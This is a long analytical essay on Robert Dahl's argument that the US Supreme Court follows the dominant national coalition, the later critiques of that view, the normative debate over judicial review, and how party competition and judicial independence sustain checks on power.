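### What Dahl concluded

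Dahl saw American history as a succession of long-lived alliances, such as the Jacksonians of the 1830s, the Republicans after the Civil War and Roosevelt's New Deal coalition. He thought the Supreme Court belongs to the dominant alliance and supports its main policies, except in short periods when one alliance is giving way to another. By itself, he wrote, the Court is "almost powerless to affect the course of national policy".

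Even so, he thought the Court was more than an agent of the alliance. He compared its discretion to that of a powerful committee chairman in Congress, who cannot defeat what the rest of the leadership has agreed on but can often decide its timing, details and effectiveness. He thought the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials, government agencies, state governments and even regions. This was a large part of its work by the 1950s. Justice Felix Frankfurter had calculated that the review of administrative action made up a third of the cases the Court decided on their merits.

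This exception is substantial, because people need protection from officials who detain them unlawfully and from states that bar citizens from voting. Dahl's article doesn't report how often the Court restrained such officials and states.

Dahl argued that the justices have power of their own because Americans accept their readings of the Constitution as uniquely legitimate. The justices' main task is to lend this legitimacy to the alliance's basic policies. When the alliance is divided, the Court can intervene successfully if it acts on norms that political leaders already share but have not managed to turn into law. Dahl thought this probably explained *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, and earlier rulings that had widened Black citizens' freedom to vote. At its best, he added, the Court also confers legitimacy on the rights and restraints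 that democracy needs to work.

Funston agreed that the Court's power to approve policies matters more than its power to reject them. Justices who belong to the ruling alliance can use that power to approve its abuses as easily as its reforms.

### Later decisions and state laws

Dahl's figures end just as the Court, under Chief Justice Earl Warren, was becoming much more active. Casper's *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976) lists 28 decisions against federal laws between 1958 and 1974, or about 1.6 a year, compared with roughly 0.5 a year in Dahl's period. Most concerned individual rights. The Court struck down laws that took away people's citizenship, penalised Communists or gave servicewomen worse family benefits than servicemen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down an act of Congress under the First Amendment for the first time, stopping the Post Office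 from holding back foreign Communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

These cases made Dahl's finding about the First Amendment out of date, and they weaken his view that the Court had hardly affected basic liberties. They weaken his claim about ruling coalitions less. In 1964, for example, the justices struck down a ban on passports for Communist Party members. Congress had passed the ban in 1950 over President Truman's veto, so even the original majority had not included the president, and the anti-Communist panic had since faded. The Court did obstruct a current majority in December 1970, when it ruled that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections, but Congress and the states reversed that decision by constitutional amendment within seven months.

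But an old law can still hurt people. Congress had left the passport ban in place for 14 years, and few politicians had anything to gain from helping Communists. A court that struck down only laws left by past coalitions would still protect people whom nobody in power cared to defend.

Casper also objected that Dahl had left out two large parts of the Court's work, its interpretation of federal statutes and its review of state and local law. Much of what the Warren Court is famous for came from reviewing state and local law, including the rulings that ended official prayers in public schools and changed criminal procedure across the country. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), it required both houses of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. In Alabama, where the case arose, some state senate districts had about 41 times as many people as others. The legislators who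 would have had to redraw the map owed their seats to it, and voters in the crowded districts couldn't outvote them.

Funston excluded such cases, correctly reasoning that a decision against a state does not show how the justices treat a national majority. But people in Alabama needed protection from Alabama's legislators, whatever the rest of the country thought. If the national coalition was willing to see the map changed but had not acted, the Court gave Alabamians protection that competition among politicians had not. Casper's evidence is therefore more relevant to protection than to majority rule, the subject of Dahl's dispute with the Court's defenders.

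### Realignments and cautious justices

Funston thought Dahl had understated his own case. He sorted the decisions by whether they fell in a period of *realignment*, when many voters change sides and a new party coalition takes over, as in the 1850s and the early 1930s. He argued that the justices rarely even try to block a lawmaking majority outside these periods. Conflict arises when a new coalition comes to power and faces justices chosen by the old one, and it ends as those justices leave.

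The explanation is plausible, but Funston admitted that most of the conflicts in his realignment periods came from just one period, 1928 to 1936. His pattern therefore depends largely on the same dispute over the New Deal that dominates Dahl's figures.

He also saw that the theory doesn't require the ruling coalition to be a popular majority. A coalition could dominate through wealth or through control of the media or armed force, and the Court would still come to reflect its values. If so, appointments offer no protection against the most worrying case, a group that has seized control of the government, because that group could fill the Court like any other coalition.

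Scholars have kept returning to Dahl's article. The *Emory Law Journal* published two studies of it, Rosenberg's *The Road Taken* (2001) and Epstein, Knight and Martin's *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker* (2001). Epstein and colleagues accept that the Court seldom defies elected politicians for long but disagree with Dahl about why. Dahl assumed that justices vote for the policies they sincerely prefer, which resemble those of the politicians who chose them. Epstein and colleagues argue that justices often want something else but, because Congress and the president can undo a decision or refuse to carry it out, justices who want a lasting influence on the law adapt their decisions to what those branches will accept. They compare the two explanations using the Court's constitutional civil rights cases.

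The explanations predict different behavior when appointments are slow. If Dahl is right, a Court full of an old coalition's appointees will keep striking down the new coalition's laws. Strategic justices would back down while the elected branches were united enough to retaliate and become bolder when those branches were too divided to respond.

The New Deal conflict gives some support to the strategic account. The Court began to uphold major economic regulation in the spring of 1937, before its membership changed. Roosevelt's first appointee, Hugo Black, did not take his oath until 19 August, according to the Historical Society's list. In December 1936 the justices had already voted privately to uphold a state minimum wage in one of the decisive cases. Roosevelt did not ask Congress for power to add up to six justices until February, so that threat probably does not explain the vote. His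 landslide re-election in November 1936 may have influenced the justices, or the swing voter, Owen Roberts, may simply have seen this case differently, and it is hard to tell which from a single vote.

### The laws that Congress never passed

All these counts cover only laws that Congress enacted, so they miss proposals that legislators dropped because they expected the Court to strike them down. Casper raises this point in a footnote and finds it plausible that members of Congress consider likely rulings when deciding what to pass.

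Leaving out the bills that Congress abandons could change the result substantially. Suppose Congress considers 50 bills that the justices would reject. It abandons 30 for that reason and passes the other 20. The Court strikes down all 20, but Congress eventually gets its way on 15. A researcher who counts only decisions will conclude that the Court prevailed in five of 20 cases, or 25 per cent. With the abandoned bills included, the Court stopped 35 of 50, or 70 per cent.

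The bills that survive are also unlikely to be typical. Legislators who expect a court challenge will tend to persist with the policies they care about most and are most confident of winning. Dahl's sample may therefore overrepresent determined majorities, which would exaggerate how easily a majority can overcome the Court.

Cautious justices distort the record in the opposite direction. If they avoid decisions that Congress would reverse, they strike down only laws on which they expect to win, and the reversal rate makes them look stronger than they are. If the Court and Congress could each predict perfectly what the other would do, the Court might never strike down an important law, whether it was powerful or weak. Congress would not pass a law that a powerful Court would strike down, and a weak Court would not challenge a law that Congress was sure to restore.

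So a reversal rate can't measure the Court's power unless we know something about the bills that legislators dropped. Evidence might come from committee debates in which members reject a proposal on constitutional grounds, though politicians can cite the Constitution to excuse a choice made for other reasons. Even with good evidence of deterrence, we would still need to know what kinds of laws the Court had deterred. Before 1938, for example, fear of another defeat in the Court may have discouraged Congress from trying again to ban child labour by statute.

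### Slower turnover since 1957

Dahl's mechanism depends on frequent vacancies, and vacancies have become rarer. The Supreme Court Historical Society's list shows that 25 new justices joined the Court after Charles Whittaker took his oath in March 1957, the latest being Ketanji Brown Jackson in June 2022. That is an average of one every 31 months, compared with Dahl's figure of 22. The Supreme Court's *Oaths Taken by the Current Court* listed no newer justice in September 2026, which raises the average to about 33 months.

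A coalition needs five appointments for a majority on the nine-member Court. That would take a little over nine years at Dahl's rate and about 13 years at a rate of one every 31 months. Thirteen years is longer than any president can now serve and longer than either party has held the White House in one stretch since Truman left it in 1953.

Vacancies also occur unevenly. Nobody joined the Court between August 1994 and September 2005. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his four years as president. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each served eight years and appointed two, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four years. After Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, the Senate's Republican majority refused to consider Obama's nominee, and one of Trump's appointees took the seat. The president and the Senate are often not allies, though Dahl treated them as parts of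 one alliance.

Baumgardner and TerBeek (2022), in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court*, call Dahl's view of the Court "no longer defensible". They draw on research about Congress's declining capacity, the insecurity of modern party majorities and the growth of an organised conservative legal movement. Each is a problem for Dahl's theory. If neither party stays in power for long, the Court has no lasting alliance to join. A Congress that struggles to legislate will struggle to reverse the Court's decisions, so a ruling that an earlier Congress would have overcome in a year may now stand indefinitely. If a movement trains and recommends lawyers who share its views, those appointed to the Court may hold to those views for decades after the coalition that chose them has lost an election.

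Justices can also time their retirement so that a sympathetic president picks their successor. KSL's *Justice Alito says he is staying on Supreme Court for another term* (2026) reports that some conservatives have urged Samuel Alito, 76, and Clarence Thomas, 78, to leave while Trump is president and Republicans control the Senate. Alito has declined for now. When justices do time their retirements this way, a party can keep a seat for generations, and vacancies no longer bring the Court closer to the voters' latest choice.

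Dahl's theory still partly holds in 2026. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, and Republicans hold the presidency and both houses of Congress, so the Court's majority and the lawmaking majority are politically aligned. But the Court has ruled against the president on several major matters, including his global tariffs and his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Those cases concerned executive actions, which Dahl's count of federal statutes does not include, and he had expected the Court to be more effective against officials than against Congress.

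## Whether basic rights need a court to protect them

In 1957, Dahl asked whether the Supreme Court had protected minorities. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he asked whether a democracy should give a court that job.

The usual case for having courts protect basic rights assumes that some rights are too important for a majority to override, that judges are more likely than elected politicians to respect those rights, and that citizens lose little of democratic value when judges have the final say. Dahl accepted a version of the first assumption, doubted that judges respect rights better, and firmly rejected the idea that the democratic loss is small.

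### Rights inside and outside the democratic process

In Dahl's account, a fully democratic process lets citizens participate effectively, counts their votes equally at the decisive stage, gives them a chance to understand the issues and leaves them in control of the agenda. A government that jails its critics fails these tests even if it wins every vote in parliament. Dahl therefore thought that people who want a court to limit majorities misdescribe democracy when they call it, as they often do, a mere procedure that could produce any result, however cruel.

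Gunneflo (2008), in *Demokrati och lagprövning*, a Swedish comparison of four writers on judicial review, sets out how Dahl sorted rights by their relation to this process:

- Some rights are part of the process, such as free speech, a free press, assembly, voting and association. Where people lack them, the democratic process does not exist.
- Others lie outside the process, but it needs them to work. Dahl was vague about these, and wrote of the distribution of wealth, income, education and status.
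- A few are neither part of the process nor necessary to it, but respect for people's equal worth requires them. His example is a fair trial.

If the rights to speak freely and vote are part of democracy, a majority that abolishes them can't claim democratic authority for doing so. Dahl therefore saw no conflict between democracy and these rights.

The other two classes are harder to keep apart. A government that convicts an opposition leader in a sham trial removes a competitor, just as it would by striking her name off the ballot, so fair trials also seem necessary to the process. Gunneflo reports that another Swedish scholar, Hermansson, thinks the second class may cover private property as well as rights to work, health care and education. A court that could enforce all of these rights would have a very wide mandate. It could even revive the decisions favouring property owners over wage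 earners that Dahl criticised in 1957.

### Quasi guardianship

Guardianship is Plato's idea that a specially qualified few should govern. Dahl called judges with the last word on legislation *quasi guardians*. They resemble guardians because voters cannot remove them, but they rule on only some questions in an otherwise democratic system. He argued that the more rights such judges have the final say over, the fewer questions remain for citizens and their representatives. Even if the judges ruled only on fundamental rights, citizens would lose control of those questions. He also thought guardianship would stunt a people's moral capacities, much as paternalism stunts an individual's. The American judge Learned Hand had made a similar complaint in 1958. *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutional Review* (Zurn, 2002) quotes him as saying he would find it "most irksome" to live under "a bevy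 of Platonic Guardians", even if he knew how to choose them.

Dahl's trade-off is convincing for a question like whether to permit abortion, but less so for the rights he considered part of democracy. If a legislature bans the main opposition party and a court overturns the ban, the court has narrowed the legislature's authority, but citizens have more control than they had under the ban.

Dahl allowed for such cases. According to Gunneflo, he accepted review that protects rights in the first two classes. He wrote in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* that a supreme court should be able to overturn federal laws and decrees that seriously impinge on the rights to speak, assemble, vote and organise. The Mises Review notes that he would not let a court go further, because it would then become an unelected legislature.

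Gunneflo cites the legal scholar Joakim Nergelius, who finds this inconsistent with Dahl's general hostility to judicial review. Nergelius is right, because a court with the last word on free speech is a quasi guardian over one of democracy's most important rights. Dahl's position also has the odd result that judges could overturn a law that censors newspapers but not one that abolishes fair trials, although they know more about trials than about newspapers.

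### Courts as referees

John Hart Ely, an American legal scholar, gave a better reason for drawing the line near the political process. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), which Dahl cited with approval, Ely argued that judges have no special insight into which values are fundamental and should leave that choice to legislatures. In his view, judges should step in when the political process malfunctions. This happens when people in office block the channels of political change to stay there, or when a majority, out of hostility or prejudice, denies a minority the protection it gives everyone else. Alabama's unequal districts are a clear example of the first malfunction. Judges were better suited than legislators to rule on those districts, even if they were no wiser, because they did not owe their seats to the map.

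Ely therefore rejects the assumption that judges are generally better than politicians at identifying rights, but keeps it where politicians would be judging their own case. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1980 that judges cannot find a malfunction in the political process without making the value judgments Ely wanted them to avoid. Laws against burglary burden burglars, whom most people dislike. To say that hostility to burglars is justified and hostility to gay people is prejudice, a judge has to decide what each group has done wrong, if anything. This is a serious problem for Ely's argument about minorities, but much less so for his argument about elections, where the conflict of interest is usually easy to see.

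*Not Lochner!*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, challenges Ely's boundary. It argues that courts can promote democracy even when they enforce substantive rights, such as those concerning intimate relations, because democracy needs several forums that draw in different parts of the public.

### Courts as guardians of principle

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should protect substantive rights openly. In a lecture published as *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he called the supposed conflict between judicial review and democracy "the snake in the garden". In *Freedom's Law* (1996), he denied that the two conflict in principle, because he rejected the idea that democracy means doing what most people want. He defined democracy as a system whose institutions treat every member with equal concern and respect. He thought elected legislatures usually do this best,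 but that when they fail, there is no democratic objection to another institution that does better.

Dworkin left questions of *policy*, such as how to help the economy grow, to elected politicians, who hear from voters and lobbyists. He thought judges should settle questions of *principle*, meaning what a society owes each individual, because judges do not depend on the votes of the majority that a right would restrain. Gunneflo points out that many questions are both. A law against racial discrimination can aim to promote social harmony, to give people what they are owed, or both.

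Dworkin argued that if a court strikes down a law against burning the flag in protest, and is correct that free speech covers the protest, citizens end up with more democracy than they had. In 1989 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a protester who had burned a flag in Dallas. Congress responded with a federal ban, which the Senate passed by 91 to 9, and the Court struck that down in 1990 by five votes to four. Supporters of a ban then sought a constitutional amendment, which in 2006 fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

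Dahl found hardly any cases like the flag-burning one in the record up to 1957. A large majority at the time wanted to punish political speech, the Court stopped it, and the majority never got its way. Few politicians gained anything by defending flag burners. The rules for amending the Constitution also protected the decision, since without them a simple majority in each house could have undone it. Dworkin's argument also depends on the Court being right about free speech.

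### Waldron's conditional case against review

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks that citizens lose something when judges settle a question about rights for them, even if the judges are right. A good ruling may compensate for that loss but does not remove it. When the citizens' representatives get the question wrong, the mistake is in a sense the citizens' own, and they can correct it.

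In his 2006 essay, he opposes *strong judicial review*, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or change its effect. He does not object to *weak judicial review*, in which courts can only examine a statute and report that it violates rights. Nor does he object to courts reviewing officials' conduct, so a police chief who ignores the law would still answer to a judge.

The argument also assumes a society that meets four conditions:

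- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, with universal adult suffrage and a representative legislature.
- Its courts work reasonably well too.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- They disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

In such a society, Waldron sees no reason to expect better decisions from judges, because precedent and the wording of legal texts distract them from the moral question. Britain's Parliament legalised abortion and sex between men in the 1960s and abolished the death penalty for murder, after debates that he thinks disprove the claim that legislators can't handle rights responsibly. American courts, by contrast, struck down 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. Judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote, so strong review replaces the votes of citizens and their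 representatives with those of a few unelected judges, which Waldron does not consider a small loss to democracy. In a passage reproduced in *Waldron on Democracy*, he grants Dworkin's point that democracy and individual rights are not fundamentally opposed. His own objection to strong review is based on the right to participate.

Waldron's conditions exclude many of the cases in which people most need protection. The segregated South had neither effective universal suffrage nor a general commitment to minority rights. Waldron accepts that particular countries may need judicial review to deal with legislative failures over race, sex or religion. *Judicial Review in Troubled Times* (Issacharoff, 2019) starts from countries where the conditions do not hold and examines how courts can preserve the structures of democratic government.

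Waldron's position is harder to defend because a country that meets his conditions today can't be sure it will still meet them in 30 years. Once a majority has turned against a minority, it is unlikely to set up a strong court to restrain itself. A country may therefore have reason to set up the court in advance, provided the court would still be independent when needed.

Other critics accept the conditions and still favour review. *In Defense of Judicial Review* argues that its opponents must also show that the harm to democracy outweighs any improvement in decisions. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, distinguishes two errors, enforcing a right too little and enforcing it too much. If failing to protect a right is usually the worse error, it makes sense to let both the legislature and a court block a law. This holds even if the court is no better than the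 legislature at recognising rights, as long as it catches some violations that the legislature misses.

Suppose a legislature passes 1,000 laws, of which 100 violate rights. A court that strikes down half of the bad laws and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the good ones would stop 50 violations but lose 45 good laws. This does more good than harm if the violations are grave and the lost laws were minor, but more harm than good if the lost laws include a ban on child labour, because the court's mistakes then injure people's rights too.

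### Bargaining instead of suing

Girardeau Spann, a law professor at Georgetown, doubted that racial minorities should rely on the Supreme Court even when their rights were at stake. *Pure Politics* (Spann, 1990) begins with seven decisions from the Court's 1988 term that hurt minority interests. One struck down a Richmond, Virginia, programme that reserved a share of city contracting for minority-owned businesses. Half of Richmond's population was Black, but Black contractors had received 0.67 per cent of its main construction contracts.

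Spann's explanation is that legal doctrine leaves judges a great deal of discretion, and they exercise it according to values they share with the majority. He calls the Court "veiled majoritarian" because it advances popular preferences at minorities' expense while appearing to stand above politics. Spann argued that minorities could do better in ordinary politics, where a group can join coalitions and today's majority has some reason to treat it decently because the majority may need its help tomorrow. The American Prospect (1990) similarly suggested that a conservative Court might push people back into democratic politics and so produce more lasting change than a liberal one.

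Later events soon partly supported Spann's view. Congress used the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to override at least four of the seven decisions. The Richmond decision survived because the Court had based it on the Constitution, which Congress can't change by statute. In that case, the Court struck down a programme that Black residents had won through politics, in a city where they held a majority of council seats. In 2013 the Court similarly disabled a central part of the Voting Rights Act, which the Senate had renewed seven years earlier by 98 to 0.

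The strongest reply is that people need something to offer before they can bargain, and a majority can prevent a minority from having it. For much of the early twentieth century, the Texas Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primary elections, which in practice decided who held office. The Supreme Court ended the white primary in 1944, and the share of Black southerners registered to vote rose from roughly 3 per cent in 1940 to about 20 per cent in 1952. The ruling gave some Black southerners the means to bargain, although most still could not vote.

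Spann's advice therefore suits a large group with secure votes better than one without them, and it offers little to a prisoner or a lone defendant. Spann did not think minorities could avoid the Court, and he called their position an insoluble dilemma. He hoped they could at least stop depending on the Court and take responsibility for their own interests.

### Democracies without strong review

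Dahl thought that democracies in which no court has the last word on basic rights do not treat people noticeably worse than other democracies do. If he was right, basic rights do not need such a court to protect them. *Don't Just Do Something, Stand There* (Herrington 2002), a hostile review of Dahl's later book, quotes his claim that "differences in rights and liberties cannot be attributed to constitutional systems". Herrington answers that British reporters would value the First Amendment, and that France held one of his clients for a year without charge. The point about reporters has some force, because American courts have used the First Amendment to limit libel suits. The French case is weaker evidence for judicial review, because France has a constitutional court.

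The Netherlands is a weaker test of whether basic rights need a court than it first appears. Article 120 of its constitution forbids courts to review the constitutionality of acts of parliament, but Article 94 requires them not to apply statutes that conflict with binding treaty provisions, including those of the European Convention on Human Rights. A Dutch judge who finds that a statute violates free speech can therefore refuse to apply it, which is close to what Waldron calls strong review.

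Dutch courts have also failed to use powers they did have. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents and demanded that many repay whole allowances because of small errors. The highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

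Britain has weak review. Under the Human Rights Act, a court can declare a statute incompatible with Convention rights, but the statute stays in force. As Waldron explains, a minister can then use a fast-track procedure to amend it. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled against a 2001 law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The ruling gave the detainees no legal right to release, and they remained in custody until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005 with a system of restrictions on suspects' movements and contacts. The ruling therefore helped to end the detentions even though it was not binding, but by then some of the men had been held for more than three years. Britain is also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, so its politicians do not decide questions of rights alone.

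New Zealand comes closest to a real test of whether rights need a court to protect them. Its courts must apply a statute even if it violates the Bill of Rights Act of 1990, although they try to interpret it to avoid the violation. In 2010 Parliament took the vote from every sentenced prisoner. The High Court declared in 2015 that this was inconsistent with the right to vote, but the ban remained. In 2020 Parliament restored the vote to people serving less than three years. In 2025 a new government announced that it would bring back the full ban. Dahl counted voting among the rights inseparable from democracy, but only some prisoners regained it, and only under a sympathetic majority.

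A strong court does not guarantee a better result. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a ban on voting by longer-serving prisoners in 2002, and the ban did not return. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that states may deny the vote even to people who have finished their sentences. The outcome depends on what the constitution says and who interprets it, as well as on who makes the final decision.

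These comparisons suggest that a rich, long-established democracy can protect most rights most of the time without strong judicial review. They cannot show that such review would add nothing there, or what would happen in a country with weak parties or a history of persecution. Countries also choose their institutions for reasons connected with rights. West Germany, for example, created a powerful constitutional court after Nazi rule, so anyone comparing countries has to separate the court's effect from the effect of the history that led to it.

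### Which written rights make a difference

Legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tried to reduce this problem by using data on many more countries. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), they examined whether governments in 186 countries respected six political rights better in practice when their constitutions promised them. They expected these promises to make more difference for *organisational rights*, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, than for *individual rights* such as free speech. A union has members, money and leaders whose positions depend on its survival, so it can strike, lobby or sue when the government threatens it. A person who wants to criticise the government often has to defend that right alone.

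As expected, organisational rights, but not individual ones, were associated with better treatment in practice. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg extended the work to religious freedom, which they class as organisational, and to the rights to education, health care and freedom from torture, which they class as individual. They added case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia, and survey experiments in Turkey and the United States. They concluded that even organisational rights are more likely to slow a determined government than to stop it.

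This supports Dahl's belief that protection comes from groups able to resist, but counts against his view that constitutional rules are trivial, because the written right seems to help those groups survive. However, the causation could run the other way, since a country with strong unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution and more likely to respect them anyway. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to deal with this problem, but no method can fully remove it when countries choose their own constitutions.

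*Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018) found little evidence that independent courts or judicial review made written rights more effective. This is evidence against expecting courts to transform a country's record on rights. It is weaker evidence about whether courts help in individual cases, because researchers measure respect for rights with broad national scores. If a court frees 50 of a country's thousands of wrongly imprisoned people, the country's score may not change.

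## How party competition sustains or disables formal checks

Political parties are among the organisations that Chilton and Versteeg expected to defend their own rights. Unlike unions and churches, parties have members in the offices that exercise most formal checks. A party can use a veto or an investigation against a rival, or hold back to protect its own leader. Parties also help decide whether courts stay independent, since politicians who expect to soon be in opposition have reason to want judges who don't answer to the government.

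### When one party holds several branches

Madison expected senators to defend the Senate and presidents to defend the presidency because their ambitions were tied to their offices. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that parties broke this connection early in American history. A senator whose party holds the White House gains little by embarrassing the president and may lose his seat if the president becomes unpopular. Branches therefore compete when rival parties control them and mostly cooperate when one party does. Pildes argued in a 2007 lecture that competition between parties, not branches, is the central dynamic of government, according to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

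Recent presidents have rarely vetoed bills when their own party controlled both houses of Congress. From 2001 to January 2025, four presidents vetoed 47 bills, 44 of them while the other party controlled at least one house. George W. Bush vetoed one bill in his first six years and 11 in his last two, after the Democrats had won both houses, although his constitutional power had not changed. Vetoes are an imperfect measure, though, because a president's allies in Congress may drop a bill he dislikes before it reaches him.

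Congressional investigations also seem to depend on party. By Democrats' count, House Republicans took 140 hours of sworn testimony on whether Bill Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list, but only 12 hours on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib under Bush. Levinson and Pildes also cite the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who found in 1999 that Congress gave executive agencies less discretion when the president belonged to the other party.

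David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) is the main evidence against them. Mayhew found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed important laws and ran highly publicised investigations of the executive about as often when one party held both branches as when control was split. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz counted investigations from 1953 to 2006 and found more under divided control. The results may differ partly because the parties were loose alliances for much of the period Mayhew studied. Pildes wrote in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (2011) that the two parties had not been so radically separated since the late nineteenth century.

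Factions once provided much of the check on power within a party. In 1937 Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate's seats, yet the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court back to committee, which killed it. Many conservative southern Democrats and some liberals opposed the plan. Anyone who assumed that one-party control removes every check would have wrongly predicted the outcome of one of the most important conflicts between an American president and a court.

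Supermajority rules also limit what a governing party can do. Most bills have long needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. But a simple majority can change the rule, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The rule also restrains new laws much better than it restrains a president. A minority of 41 senators can block a bill the president wants but cannot open an investigation, and the president's allies can use the same rule to block a law that would limit presidential power.

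Congress may also be passive because it has lost the ability to act. Wald (2007), a retired federal appeals judge, says Congress has let its workings deteriorate so far that it could not stand up to an overbearing executive even if it wanted to. If that is right, party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because a Congress controlled by the opposing party would fail too. But vetoes and investigations increase under divided control, which suggests that motive still matters a great deal, though an investigation takes less cooperation than a law.

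The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls members of Congress "situational constitutionalists" if they defend its powers only in some situations. It regards their behaviour as a breakdown of the separation of powers, even though the parties still check each other. Unlike an institutional check, a partisan check stops working when one party wins both the presidency and Congress, which is when a president has the most freedom to act. Balkinization (2006) quotes the columnist David Broder, who hoped for new members committed to Congress as an institution, but such members would still need their party's support to be re-elected. Levinson and Pildes considered giving the opposition powers of its own, as in Germany, where a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

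The argument also applies outside the United States. In an abstract on the Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues that parties and electoral systems can join powers that a constitution separates, and separate powers that it joins. Britain's constitution joins the cabinet to the majority in Parliament, but Conservative MPs forced out Margaret Thatcher in 1990 and Boris Johnson in 2022. Their party's rules let them vote on their leader, which is a formal check, though it belongs to a private organisation. American legislators have no comparable way to replace a president from their own party.

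### Presidents who claim a mandate

A president can make his own party less willing to resist him by claiming that voters gave him a mandate for his programme. In his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, Dahl (1988) called this claim a myth. An election gives the winner legal authority and shows how many voters preferred him to the other candidates. Those who claim a mandate add that a clear majority chose him *because of* his policies, and that his policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. Vote totals can't establish why people voted as they did, so an election result doesn't justify that conclusion.

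Surveys can sometimes establish whether voters supported a president's policies, but Dahl found little support in them for presidents' claims to a mandate. He drew on Stanley Kelley's study of the landslides of 1964 and 1972, in which no more than 21 per cent of respondents named any one of the winner's main policies as a reason to like him or his party. Ronald Reagan claimed a mandate in 1980 after winning just under 51 per cent of the vote. He won by a landslide in 1984, but Democratic candidates for the House received 52 per cent of the vote that year. Donald Trump claimed an "unprecedented and powerful mandate" in 2024 after winning 49.8 per cent of the vote.

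The framers had no theory of a presidential mandate, and early presidents deferred to Congress as the people's representative. Andrew Jackson was the first president to claim a mandate, in his fight against the Bank of the United States in the 1830s. Woodrow Wilson, writing as a political scientist in 1908, went further, arguing that only the president speaks for the whole nation, while members of Congress speak for localities. On that view, a legislator who blocks the president is obstructing the people. In 1973, as the Watergate scandal grew, Richard Nixon's aide Patrick Buchanan suggested charging the president's accusers with "seeking to destroy the democratic mandate of 1972".

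Dahl thought these claims weakened both Congress's and the public's control over presidents. He also argued that parties had become less independent as presidents and candidates learned to address voters directly. Members of Congress chose their party's presidential candidates until 1824. Conventions took over in the 1830s, and primary elections have since given the choice to voters. A president who is popular with those voters can now threaten legislators from his own party. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. Four of them retired, four lost their primaries and two won re-election in 2022.

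A president who claims a mandate may still fail to carry it out. Dahl noted that Congress kept most of the domestic programmes that Reagan's supporters said voters had rejected. Democrats held the House throughout Reagan's presidency, so the outcome fits Levinson and Pildes's argument that the opposing party does the checking.

Dahl saw democratic benefits in parties as well as a threat. They had let popular majorities organise, and he also counted politicians' influence over Supreme Court appointments, which he had described in 1957, as a democratic gain. But the same influence gives a president who leads a lasting majority friendlier judges. Dahl was drawn to the view that only a fundamental change in the Constitution, or in Americans' democratic beliefs, could solve the problem of the presidency, and he rejected giving up those beliefs. He pointed out that of 22 countries continuously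 democratic since about 1950, only four had a president with significant power who did not depend on the legislature's confidence.

### Independent courts as insurance

The *insurance theory* holds that many parties leave judges alone, even when they could fill courts and ignore them, because politicians fear losing office. A governing party tolerates rulings against it because the same judges will protect it when its opponents govern. Ramseyer (1994) gave an early version in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, in which a party that accepts independent judges has less control over policy while in office but more influence when it is out. A party that expects to govern indefinitely gives up that control and gets nothing in return.

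Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to constitution writing in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). He argued that politicians who are unsure of winning the first elections will want a strong court in case they lose. South Korea's parties faced that uncertainty in 1987 and created a powerful constitutional court. Mongolia's former Communists, who dominated the drafting of the 1992 constitution, set up a weaker one.

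Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, asks what would keep such an arrangement going once it exists. He treats an independent court as a way for competing parties to enforce restraint on one another, and his formal model identifies three conditions for their continued support:

- The political system is competitive enough.
- The court's doctrine is moderate enough.
- The parties are averse to risk and care enough about the future.

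Stephenson also reports that a "preliminary" statistical test confirmed his main hypotheses. Aydın (2013) states in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* that the test covered 159 countries. A sample that large includes many dictatorships, so the result may partly reflect that democracies have freer courts.

### A repeated game

A simple game with invented numbers, which is not Stephenson's own model, illustrates why each of these conditions matters. Two parties compete for office in every period. If the party in office rules without restraint, it gains 10 and the other party loses 14. If it obeys an independent court, both get 0. After one violation, whichever party holds office rules without restraint from then on.

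Suppose each party expects to govern half the time. After a breakdown, a party gains 10 in half the periods and loses 14 in the other half, an average loss of 2 per period. A party considering breaking the rules must weigh an immediate gain of 10 against these future losses. If it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, the losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which reaches 10 when *d* is five-sixths. If a period is a four-year term, the losses deter the party only if it discounts the future by no more than about 4.5 per cent a year. A leader who expects to leave politics soon may discount it much more.

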